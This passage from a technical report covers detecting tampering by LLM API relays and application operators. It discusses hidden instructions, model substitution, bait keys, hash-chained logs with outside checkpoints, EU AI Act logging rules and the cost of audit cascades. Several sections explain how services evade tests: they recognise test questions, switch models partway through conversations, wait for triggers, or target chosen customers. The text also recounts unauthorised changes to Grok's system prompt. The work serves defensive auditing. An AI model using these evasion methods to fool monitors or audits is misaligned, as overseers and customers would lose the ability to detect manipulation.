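The surpluses closely match the accuracy results. Of the six relays flagged in both rounds, five had a large surplus, and none of the other 13 relays in the second round did. Hidden instructions may therefore explain part of the lower accuracy, although a relay that substitutes models could also add text for other reasons. Wang and colleagues found a similar link on commercial services, where token counts were consistent with an added system prompt when their tool-choice test disagreed with a text-based test.

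Token counts would be less useful for detecting a short hidden instruction. A sentence telling the model to prefer bananas takes perhaps 20 tokens, and some relays' counts differed from the official ones by several hundred in either direction. A relay could also leave the hidden tokens out of the count it reports, though it would then have to pay for them itself.

### Bait

A tester can put bait in a request, such as a working but worthless password or access key, and watch for anyone trying to use it. Honest parties have no reason to touch the bait, so false alarms are very rare and a single attempt is strong evidence of theft, even if theft is uncommon. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports that 17 of the 428 relays surveyed accessed planted credentials.

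Each relay should get its own key, so that a hit shows which relay received that key. Even then, the thief could be another company further along the path, such as the provider. Getting no hit proves little, because a thief may store the key for later or recognise it as bait.

A stolen key is also evidence of spying rather than of altered responses. This test would not detect a relay that edits recommendations but doesn't steal passwords. To detect edits, the tester has to send a request worth tampering with, such as one for the command to install a well-known software package. The tester knows the correct package name and can see at once whether the response contains a different one. The setup requests that Wu and colleagues used work this way, but a relay looking for valuable targets might ignore an account that never runs the commands it receives.

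### When a service recognises the test

All these tests depend on the service treating the tester like any other customer. A relay that recognises test questions can send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Test questions stand out because few customers ask a model to flip a coin or choose a random letter 50 times. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple classifier on the vocabulary of common test questions. It identified 98% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of real users' requests, so a relay could avoid detection at almost no extra expense.

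Asking the model to name itself is no more reliable. In Tian's experiments, a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute identified itself as the advertised model.

Questions about obscure facts are harder to recognise. Tian's classifier caught none of them before it had seen an example, and 40% after seeing one. Fang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for each reference model and can rewrite them in everyday language. One version of the test sent each question in its own request, without special instructions, and still detected all ten substitutions tried. A customer might ask one such question, but an account that asks hundreds would still look unusual.

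A relay can also wait until partway through a conversation to switch models. Tian studied a relay that uses the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the next four. Later turns cost the most because the calling program resends the whole conversation every turn, so the switch saves 52% to 61% of the bill. The switch is also hard to notice because the substitute imitates the style of the earlier replies. When Claude Haiku took over from Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%.

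The usual reference also fails in long conversations, because even an unaltered model's responses depend on what came earlier in the conversation. When asked for a random digit, a Gemma model from Google nearly always chose 3 in a new conversation and usually chose 7 in a long one. A tester who compared its long conversations with new ones would have wrongly flagged it as altered every time.

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, uses ordinary conversations as the test. After a reply arrives, the tester sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official ones by how typical it is of the advertised model. With four official replies and an honest relay, the relay's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it comes last one time in five, and at four audited turns in a row only once in 625 conversations.

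At a false-alarm rate of 5%, comparing a single turn with four official replies can catch at most 25% of substitutions, so LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of the conversations in which a relay had switched models and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. The tester needs access to the official model, must use the same settings as the relay, and must be willing to send the conversation directly to the provider.

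The relay can't recognise this test because the request is real, and the tester can wait until the reply arrives to decide whether to check it. The same approach could work for a shop's chatbot if volunteers saved their real conversations about products, since the shop couldn't tell which conversations were being saved. A consumer group would still need an honest version of the chatbot for comparison, or at least many conversations in which to look for a pattern.

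Repeating tests can help detect a service whose behaviour changes over time, as the retest of the 35 combinations showed, but not if none of the tests meets the condition that triggers the manipulation. Xie and colleagues point out that a relay can wait for a particular tool, a keyword or a certain number of requests, so a limited set of test questions may reveal nothing. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that two of the 428 relays used adaptive evasion.

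Wu and colleagues sent separate requests from accounts that held no long conversations and ran no tools. A relay that altered responses only during long conversations or tool use would have gone undetected in both rounds. A tester can cover more of these conditions by using an account for weeks, holding long conversations and connecting real tools to a machine that contains nothing of value. But nobody can guess every trigger. Saved conversations from real users help because they include any trigger that has affected one of those users.

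## What should an application record?

An application should record every message that shaped a response, and someone the operator does not control should hold proof of what the record contained. Outside tests seldom reveal why a response differs, so an investigator usually needs the application's own log, which has to show the step where the response changed.

### Fields that locate the change

Suppose a customer complains that the shop's chatbot promoted bananas. The investigator first compares the model's raw response, R_L, with the response shown, R_A. If R_L was balanced and R_A isn't, the change happened after the model responded. If R_L already favoured bananas, the investigator checks what went into the prompt: the query, the system prompt, the retrieved descriptions and any stored memories. If these are all neutral, the remaining possible causes are the model and any relay that carried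 the messages.

| Field | Manipulation an investigator would miss without it |
|---|---|
| Original query, P_U | The application turns "compare these" into "explain why bananas are better" |
| Prompt version | Someone edits the system prompt and later restores it |
| Retrieved passages, or their hashes | A supplier plants a false description and removes it after the sale |
| Memory entries read | An entry planted weeks ago steers the response, which looks like the model's own opinion |
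| Raw response, R_L | The application rewrites a balanced response, and the operator blames the model |
| Each transformation of R_L | One of several formatting steps drops the paragraph about pears |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | An agent forwards an email that its summary doesn't mention |
| Final response, R_A | The last step before display adds a recommendation, and nobody can check the customer's complaint |
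| Software and model version | A code update or a different model changes the responses while the prompt stays the same |

The arguments of a tool call are as important to record as its name. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for authorising agents lists seven minimum log fields, which include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields would show that an agent sent an email, but not that the email went to a stranger.

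Software can also lose information just before recording it. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) reports this flaw in Zhou's own logging tool for coding agents. The version for Codex joined the parts of a command with spaces, so different commands could produce the same record. For example, a command to delete one file called "old notes" would look the same as a command to delete two files, "old" and "notes". Protecting the log afterwards cannot recover the difference.

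The log should cover changes to the application as well as its conversations. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model, prompt template and settings were live on the day of the recommendation, and who approved them. According to the paper, many organisations have this information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

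### The change to Grok's prompt

The change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 shows why a prompt history matters. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

Users noticed that Grok was bringing up South African racial politics in replies to unrelated questions, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem took a few hours to fix. The manipulation was unusually easy to notice because it was so far off topic. A subtler one, such as a slight preference for one airline, might have lasted much longer.

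xAI must have had some record of the change, since it could give the time and knew that someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes. But the statement didn't name the person or quote the altered text. Grok itself gave one user what it presented as the new wording, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust, because chatbots make things up. It was also the second such case that year. Engadget notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

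A record alone would not have raised an alarm. An operator can add one by comparing the hash of the system prompt in every request with the hashes of approved versions. A mismatch means the prompt is not an approved version, whatever it contains, so false alarms should be rare. The check should run outside the control of anyone who can edit the prompt.

Afterwards, xAI published Grok's prompts publicly on GitHub and promised further checks on prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's replies around the clock. A public history is useful because anyone can keep a copy, but it can be incomplete. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI's explanation quoted a line from the system prompt that the developer Simon Willison could not find in the published history. xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, and Willison recommended automating this.

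xAI also traced the July incident to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Even a complete prompt history might not have led investigators to that update, which is why the log needs the software version too.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually edit it as well. A hash chain makes edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before, as AEX does for the pieces of a streamed response:

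h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

Here h_i is the link value stored with entry i, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. As a toy example, suppose each entry's content is a number and h_0 is 0. Instead of using a real hash, we multiply the previous link value by 10, add the new number, and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Link value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
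| 1 | Customer's query | 12 | 10 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Prompt sent to the model | 30 | 10 × 12 + 30 = 150 | 53 |
| 3 | Raw response | 45 | 10 × 53 + 45 = 575 | 90 |

If someone changes the second entry from 30 to 31, its link value should be 54, but the log still has 53. If someone deletes the second entry, the third entry's link value should be 68, but the log still has 90. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch and its position. With the toy rule, someone could easily find another number that gives the same link value, but there is no known practical way to do this with a real hash such as SHA-256.

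*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a small logging library built on this principle. In 2,000 random trials, someone with access to the log edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and recalculating the chain revealed every change. The result follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly confirm that the software has no obvious bug.

The chain has gaps, though, which the same three entries can illustrate:

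- **A false entry.** If the shop records a neutral prompt when it really sent a biased one, the chain faithfully protects the false version.
- **A missing end.** If the shop deletes the third entry, the remaining link values are still 12 and 53, and every calculation is correct.
- **An event that the shop never recorded.** The chain contains no gap where the entry should have been.
- **A complete rewrite.** After changing the second entry to 31, the shop can replace the next two link values with 54 and 3. The new chain is consistent.

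Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave assumes honest recording and can't detect a complete rewrite. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but it can do so only if the auditor independently knows where the log should end.

### Why someone else needs a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest link value, held by someone who doesn't control the log. In the example, an auditor who had received the value 90 would notice both the rewritten chain, which ends in 3, and the shortened one, which ends in 53. The auditor learns nothing about the conversations from that number, so the shop could give it to a customer group, a public timestamping service or its insurer.

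A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. In Zhou's test with a log of 600 entries, a checkpoint taken at entry 400 revealed a cut back to entry 350 but not a cut back to entry 550. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a similar log for robots, therefore suggests that a high-risk system send a checkpoint after every privileged action. For a shop that answers a million queries a day, an hourly checkpoint would leave at most about 42,000 queries unprotected, and a checkpoint every minute about 700. These limits hold only if the checkpoints arrive, so the recipient should treat a missing one as a warning.

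Checkpoints prevent an insider from changing earlier entries, but the insider can still write false new ones. Detecting those takes a second record that the insider didn't write. *Hearsay* (2026) tests such a record for AI agents. A separate process records every request that the agent's software sends to the model and every reply that comes back. A program then compares this outside record with the software's own log. Anything found only in the outside record was omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log was invented or rewritten.

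The automatic comparison is necessary because giving people the outside record did not improve their answers to questions about a run. Each log format also needs its own short comparison rule and a list of exemptions for text the software legitimately writes itself.

An outside record of model traffic would contain the prompt (P_A) and the model's response (R_L), so it would expose a shop that logged a neutral prompt after sending a biased one. It would not contain the customer's query or the response on the customer's screen (R_A), so the customer's own software has to keep copies of those. An auditor with both records could then see that a balanced R_L had become a biased R_A, even if the shop's log showed no change.

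Tool calls often leave a second record already, because emails go through a mail server and payments go through a bank. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that an employee confirmed one such email in the chat window, and the mail server's log shows that it was sent. But the separate server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim to have followed the policy. To prove the claim, an auditor would have to find an approval for every such email in the mail server's log, which is much more work.

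The table summarises which changes each arrangement reveals.

| Change | Hash chain alone | Chain with outside checkpoints | Separate record by another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or deletion inside the chain | Yes | Yes | Yes, for messages it covers |
| Complete rewrite | No | Yes, before the last checkpoint | Yes, for messages it covers |
| Missing end | No | Only if the cut reaches past a checkpoint | Yes, for messages it covers |
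| False entry from the start | No | No | Yes, for messages it covers |
| Event never logged | No | No | Yes, for messages it covers |

A chain with checkpoints is probably enough for an honest operator worried about outsiders, since the operator has no reason to falsify new entries. It also protects the log from an intruder who tries to erase earlier traces. When the operator is the suspect, only the option in the last column gives much protection, and it fails if the other party cooperates with the operator.

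### Processing time and storage

Protecting a log with a hash chain takes very little computing time. AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for adding the same event to an unprotected list in memory. That is 93 times as long, but one processor core can still handle about 44,600 events a second. If the shop records nine events for each query, one per field in the first table, the chain adds about 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.02% of the time taken by a one-second model call.

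A million queries a day would produce nine million events, or about 104 a second on average. Recording them would take a single core three to six minutes a day. The higher figure allows for slower recording in longer logs. The time per event rose to 38.9 microseconds in a log of 100,000 events, although Nakrani describes it as constant. An auditor could check the whole day's chain in under two minutes.

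Waiting until a log entry is on disk before letting an agent act delays the action. Zhou's tool waits this way, and it added a median of 85 milliseconds to each action. That figure covers the whole check, including the decision whether to allow the action, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from logging. An operator could wait only for payments and deletions, where a crash before the entry is saved would leave a serious action unrecorded.

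*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar overhead for another hash-chained log, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It notes that scanning content and asking a model to judge it take far longer than recording it.

Storage for the full text is a larger expense. If each query produces 20 KB of text, then

1,000,000 queries × 20 KB = 20 GB a day

and 180 days of logs take up 3.6 TB. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost about $72 a month. Nine chained records of 512 bytes for each query would add 4.6 GB a day, or about 0.8 TB over the same period.

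Much of this text is repeated. If 8 KB of the 20 KB is the same system prompt every time, the shop can store each version of the prompt once and put only its hash in each log entry. The full text then shrinks to 12 GB a day, or about 2.2 TB in 180 days. The saving is greater for agents, which typically resend the whole conversation with every model call, so a log that copied each prompt in full would store the first message again at every step.

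### The cost to privacy

Complete logs help investigators, but they also store private conversations. A customer asking about fruit may mention diabetes, and a thief or curious employee could read this in the log. An operator can reduce this risk in several ways, each of which makes some manipulation harder to find.

| What the operator keeps | What an auditor can still detect | What the auditor loses |
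|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any change in wording or meaning between recorded steps | Nothing |
| Hashes only | Whether two messages are identical, and whether a text that someone else supplies is the original | What changed, and whether it was harmless |
| Text with personal details removed | Most changes in meaning | Manipulation that depended on those details, such as worse offers for one postcode |
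| Full text for a short time | Manipulation that someone reports in time | Slow attacks, such as a memory entry planted months earlier |
| Encrypted text, with the key held in escrow by someone else | Everything that full text reveals, once the key holder agrees | Quick routine checks, and everything if the key is lost |

Hashes have limited use inside the application. Even applications that don't manipulate responses often reformat R_L, so its hash will usually differ from that of R_A. Hashes are more useful when someone else has the text. For example, a customer who saved a biased response can show it to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that the shop sent it. A plain hash also does little to protect the privacy of short messages, because someone who steals the hashes can hash likely questions and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing it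 prevents this, as long as the operator stores that value separately.

Encryption preserves the most evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of every event by default and lets the operator reveal individual events to an auditor. An operator who holds the only key could refuse to reveal events or claim to have lost the key, so protecting against insiders requires a key held by someone else.

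A reasonable compromise for the shop would be to keep encrypted full text for 30 days and hashes for six months. This would reduce the storage for full text from 3.6 TB to 0.6 TB. The chain has to link the hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves, so that the shop can delete an old conversation without breaking the chain and anyone who kept a copy can still prove what it said. Thirty days is too short for an assistant with long-term memory, which should keep the origin of each memory entry for as long as the entry can affect responses.

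### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, but as of December 2026 this requirement does not yet apply. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so it would almost certainly not cover a chatbot that compares fruit.

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. For an LLM-integrated application, the provider is usually the company that built the application, not the one that runs the model.

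- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. The wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
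- **Article 26** sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* summarises it.

Under an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, all three articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes.

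Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, it gives only the purposes of logging, so it doesn't clearly require R_L or the retrieved passages. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions would not satisfy the article where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. That is the paper's interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but such logs do have a real weakness. For example, a log can show that an employee approved a new system prompt without showing whether the employee read it.

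Articles 12 and 19 also don't mention hash chains, checkpoints or copies held by others. The logs they require will give investigators more evidence when an honest operator's application goes wrong. But unless someone else held a checkpoint, a dishonest operator could keep a log for the full six months and rewrite it undetected the day before an inspection.

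## How much auditing is enough, and what does it cost?

A log reveals manipulation only if someone checks it, and people can't read a million responses a day. An operator can audit a random sample closely, run a quick check on everything, or do both. The number of responses to audit depends on how rare manipulation is and how good the check is, and very little on how many responses the application sends.

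### How many audits it takes to catch one manipulated response

Suppose someone manipulates a fraction a of an application's responses, and an audit flags a manipulated response with probability d. An audit of a randomly chosen response then catches manipulation with probability a × d, and the chance that N independent audits all miss it is (1 − ad)^N. If the auditor accepts a chance h of missing everything, the number of audits needed is

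N = log(h) / log(1 − ad)

With h at 5%, this comes to roughly 3/(ad).

If a provider alters 10% of its responses and the check catches only 1% of those, ad is 0.001 and the auditor needs to check about 3,000 responses. If an insider alters one response in 10,000 and the check catches half, ad is 0.00005 and the auditor needs to check about 60,000. The insider is harder to catch, even with a check that is fifty times better, because the insider alters responses a thousand times less often.

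A service with a million queries a day produces 60,000 responses in an hour and a half. A shop with 1,000 queries a day would need two months to audit that many, even if it checked every response. Sampling therefore saves a large service a lot of money, while a small one may as well audit everything.

The formula also assumes that the check's misses are independent, which is probably too optimistic. A check that catches half of all manipulated responses might catch all the crude ones and none of the subtle ones. Against an insider who uses only subtle ones, d is zero, and more auditing with the same check doesn't help.

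### A million queries a day

Take the earlier example of 1,000,000 responses, 100 of them manipulated, and suppose that this is one day's traffic. The operator audits a random 1% with the same check, which has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each manipulated response has a 0.95% chance of ending up in the sample and triggering an alarm. The chance of at least one detection in a day is

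1 − (1 − 0.0095)^100 ≈ 61%

Over three days it rises to 94%. The price is about 100 false alarms a day.

If the operator audits 10% instead, the chance of detecting the manipulation within one day is 99.995%, but there are about 1,000 false alarms. Auditing 1% for ten days gives almost the same chance of detection and the same total number of false alarms. Auditing at the higher rate finds the manipulation sooner but doesn't reduce the total work.

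A detection here means only that one real alarm lies among about 100 false ones, so someone has to examine each alarm and recognise the real one. Counting alarms wouldn't be enough, because their daily number varies by about ten through chance alone, which hides one extra. An auditor who could only count would need about 12 million audited responses to tell this application from an honest one with 5% error either way, compared with about 31,500 for an auditor who can reliably confirm a single real alarm.

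*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves a general version of this for services that secretly substitute another model in a fraction a of responses. If honest responses almost never trigger the test, the number of queries needed grows as 1/a. If honest and substituted responses overlap heavily, it grows as 1/a². In the paper's measurements on commercial models that were easy to tell apart, a test needed roughly 8 queries when the service substituted 40% of responses and 64 when it substituted 5%, which is close to the 1/a rule.

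### What each part of the work costs

An operator's daily cost has four parts:

cost = logging + Q × c_screen + Q × p × c_check + A × c_review

Q is the number of responses, p is the share that a cheap screen flags, and A is the number of alarms that reach a person. The three c terms are unit prices.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calculates the cost of a check by a language model as the number of tokens it reads times the price per token read, plus the number it writes times the price per token written. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. The same page puts a 10 kB web page at about 2,500 tokens, so the 20 KB of text logged per query is about 5,000 tokens.

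| Part | What it involves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Full text and chained records, kept for 180 days | about $3 a day in total |
| Cheap screen | Haiku 5.5 reads 5,000 tokens and writes 10 | $0.0005 per response |
| Costly check | Opus 5.5 reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 | $0.03 per response |
| Human review | Three minutes at $40 an hour | $2 per alarm |

The storage and review prices are assumptions. The next table compares five ways to organise the work, again with 100 manipulated responses among a million. It assumes that the screen and the check each have a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that their mistakes are independent.

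| Arrangement | Screen | Check | Review | Total per day, with logging | Manipulated responses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random 1%, review alarms | – | $300 | $202 | $505 | 1 |
| Check a random 10%, review alarms | – | $3,000 | $2,019 | $5,022 | 9 or 10 |
| Check everything, review alarms | – | $30,000 | $20,188 | $50,191 | 95 |
| Screen everything, review alarms | $505 | – | $20,188 | $20,696 | 95 |
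| Screen everything, check what it flags, review what remains | $505 | $303 | $380 | $1,191 | 90 |

When people review every alarm from the screen, their time makes up 98% of the cost. Reviewing 10,094 alarms a day takes about 505 hours, or more than 60 full-time staff. Putting the costly check between the screen and the reviewers, an arrangement engineers call a cascade, cuts review time to under ten hours a day. The cheap screen then becomes the largest cost because it processes everything.

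If the application answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 4,000-token prompt and a 400-token response cost 1.2 cents. A million responses a day would cost $12,000, so the cascade would add about 10%. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, which would save another $400 a day on audits that don't need to finish before the response goes out.

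Agents cost more to monitor. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each of 20 equally long messages reads 10.5 times as much text as one that reads each message once.

### When a cascade saves less

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* explains that a cheap screen costs more than it saves when the share of cases it settles is lower than its price divided by the price of the next stage. Here that ratio is about 1.7%, and the screen clears 99% of responses, far more than it needs to save money.

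The screen's false alarms limit the saving much more than the rarity of manipulation does. The share of responses it passes on is

p = πD + (1 − π)F

where π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. As the base-rate calculation showed, almost all flagged responses are honest when manipulation is rare. The same problem appeared in a factory system described in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026). Only 8% of its images showed a defect, but the screen passed on 53%, and 85% of those were false alarms. If the shop's screen had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the costly check would cost about $1,500 a day and become the largest item.

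The independence assumption matters even more, because a second stage that repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. *Agentic Security* (2026) therefore recommends using a different provider's model or a different kind of evidence. Haiku and Opus come from the same company and would read the same text, so the $1,191 figure is optimistic.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how a language model performs as the later stage in a simulated company network. The model removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, the shop's model would dismiss 29 to 42 of the 95 real alarms raised by the screen, so the cascade would find only 53 to 66 of the 100 manipulated responses. It would also leave about 1,000 false alarms. Review would then cost around $2,100 a day and the whole cascade about $2,900, which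 is still far less than sending every alarm to a person.

Canale reduced the losses by limiting when the model could dismiss alerts. A fixed rule sent the alerts with the highest risk scores straight to human analysts, and the model could dismiss the others only when it was very confident. The full system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attack types that Canale had left out when tuning it. A shop could similarly send alarms based on strong evidence, such as an unapproved system prompt, straight to a person and let the model dismiss only alarms about wording.

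### Cascades in use

Several AI companies run cascades, mostly to stop people from misusing their models. The best measurements are in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with weapons. An early version sent all traffic through a model about a third as expensive as the final classifier, and passed roughly 10% of it on to that classifier. This first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost, much as the screen does in the shop's cascade.

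The team replaced that stage with a probe, a simple classifier that, like PIShield, reuses the answering model's internal numbers and so adds almost no computing. In December 2025 they ran the new system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It needed about an eighth as much computing as the early cascade and a fortieth as much as running one large classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing.

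Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google found a similar advantage in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They used a probe to detect prompts seeking help with a cyberattack, and sent a prompt to a language model only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to the model and made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, though the uncertainty was large. A cheaper setting still beat the model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These are test results, but they informed the probes Google has since deployed.

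Outside language models, *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) reports that the first stage of a deployed video-moderation system filtered out 97.5% of traffic before it reached the expensive model.

Some cascades use more compute than this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small classifiers that flag content on sensitive topics for a reasoning model to review, and reports that safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

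These figures show that a cascade can handle very heavy traffic at a modest cost, but not that it would catch hidden product preferences, which are harder to define than a request for help with a weapon. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a shop that calls someone else's model can't run one.

### What the screen lets through

In a cascade, nobody looks again at a response that the screen has cleared. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) measured the consequences for attacks on websites by training detectors on several families of attack and testing them on a family left out of the training data. One family tries to read files outside the folder a website is meant to share. Over ten training runs without this family, a detector built on ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of these attacks less than a 5% probability of being an attack. It caught nearly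 all of the same requests when the family was in its training data.

In another test, an older set of fixed rules filtered the traffic first, so a stronger model had to check only a fifth of it. Together they flagged 73% of recent attacks for closer examination, compared with 98% for the stronger model alone.

A screen trained on inserted advertisements could miss every slanted comparison. The operator can test for this by sending a random 1% of the responses the screen clears to the costly check. In the example, this adds about $495 a day, most of it for the check itself. Even if an insider's method evades the screen completely, the random audit still gives the operator a 61% chance each day of detecting a manipulated response.

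### Making the provider prove its work

An outside auditor can't screen a provider's traffic, but could require proof for a random sample. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for catching providers that use a cheaper model or less precise arithmetic, or that inflate token counts.

The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. As it answers each request, it stores the scores behind every word choice and sends the client a hash of them. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after the response arrives. The provider then reruns the request through the committed model at full precision, inside protected hardware, forcing the model to choose the same words as before. The proof shows how far the stored scores differ from the recomputed ones. Rounding causes small differences, while a different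 model causes many large ones.

The test flagged 42% to 99% of individual responses when a smaller model replaced the promised one, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% when the arithmetic was less precise. Guo and colleagues therefore use a 1% detection rate in their main example, which gives the figure of about 3,000 audits for a provider that cheats on 10% of requests.

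The proposed rule is more cautious, with the auditor rejecting a provider only after four or more flagged responses in a day of 3,000 audits. The auditor would then catch this provider on about 35% of days and almost certainly within a month. The estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but it is extrapolated from tests on only a few thousand honest responses, none of which were misclassified.

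Storing the scores reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by only 0.3% to 1.0%. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original response, but the provider produces few of them. The scores take up about 1 KB per token, so a 400-token response needs 400 KB, twenty times the size of the text in the shop's log for one query. A million responses a day would add 400 GB daily, so the provider has to delete the scores once the time for requesting a proof has passed.

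### Why rare manipulation escapes

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider alters at least 10% of requests. This assumption is reasonable for a provider that wants to save on computing, because using a cheaper model for one request in 10,000 would save almost nothing. It doesn't hold for someone who wants to change a decision, since one biased recommendation could win a large contract. If one response in 10,000 were altered and the detection rate were 1%, the auditor would need about three million audits, which would take 1,000 days at 3,000 a day.

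Targeted manipulation is harder for an audit to catch than rare manipulation. If the manipulator alters responses only for chosen customers, the auditor sees no altered responses (a = 0). The same happens when a service recognises test questions. Wu and colleagues also allow for relays that treat accounts or prompts differently.

IMMACULATE also excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs. Its proof, like a provider's signature, stays valid even when a dishonest shop uses its system prompt to bias the response.

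A consumer group could afford a large audit. Miao and colleagues put the price of 250 short test requests to a relay at between $0.003 and $0.048, so 60,000 would cost at most about $12. Realistic questions about products would cost more, but the group could still afford them. It would be harder to obtain responses that the manipulator wanted to alter than to pay for the requests.

One remedy would be to draw the sample from real customers, whose software could request proofs for a small random share of their own responses. A targeted customer would then have some chance of triggering a proof. Guo and colleagues' design already keeps the scores for a while in case a user asks. Each proof takes a lot of computation, though, so the provider would have to limit how many proofs customers could request.

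### Auditing risky responses more often

An operator can choose which responses to audit, and if it samples them uniformly, most of the effort goes to harmless ones. Responses about purchases deserve extra attention because someone profits from changing them, and responses about health and elections deserve it because bias there can do serious harm. The first responses after a change to the system prompt also deserve it, because that is when an insider's edit takes effect.

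Suppose 50,000 of the million daily responses fall into these groups, and the operator can afford 10,000 audits. The table shows the chance of detecting at least one manipulated response in a day if there are 100 of them and audits have a 95% detection rate.

| Audits reserved for risky responses | If 80 of the 100 manipulated responses are risky ones | If none of them are |
|---|---|---|
| No reservation, uniform sample | 61% | 61% |
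| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0% |

Reserving half the audits for topics the operator considers risky makes a detection almost certain if that judgment is correct. Reserving more brings extra detections but weakens protection if the judgment is wrong. An insider who knows the policy would also move to topics that nobody audits, such as travel or fruit. A roughly even split seems sensible unless the operator has good evidence about where manipulation occurs.

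In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured both outcomes in a related setting, where a client pays another company to train a model and wants to check the work. The company records every training step, and the auditor repeats selected steps to see whether the results match. In one approach, the auditor chooses steps at random, and in the other, the auditor takes part of the sample from steps with unusual values in the company's records.

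When the company used the wrong learning rate, a setting that controls how much each step changes the model, the unusual values often pointed to the altered steps. The targeted audit then took 49% less time than the random one in one case and 67% less in another. When the company skipped steps, the values gave almost no clue, and the targeted audit took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps were false, so a real auditor would find these savings harder to achieve.

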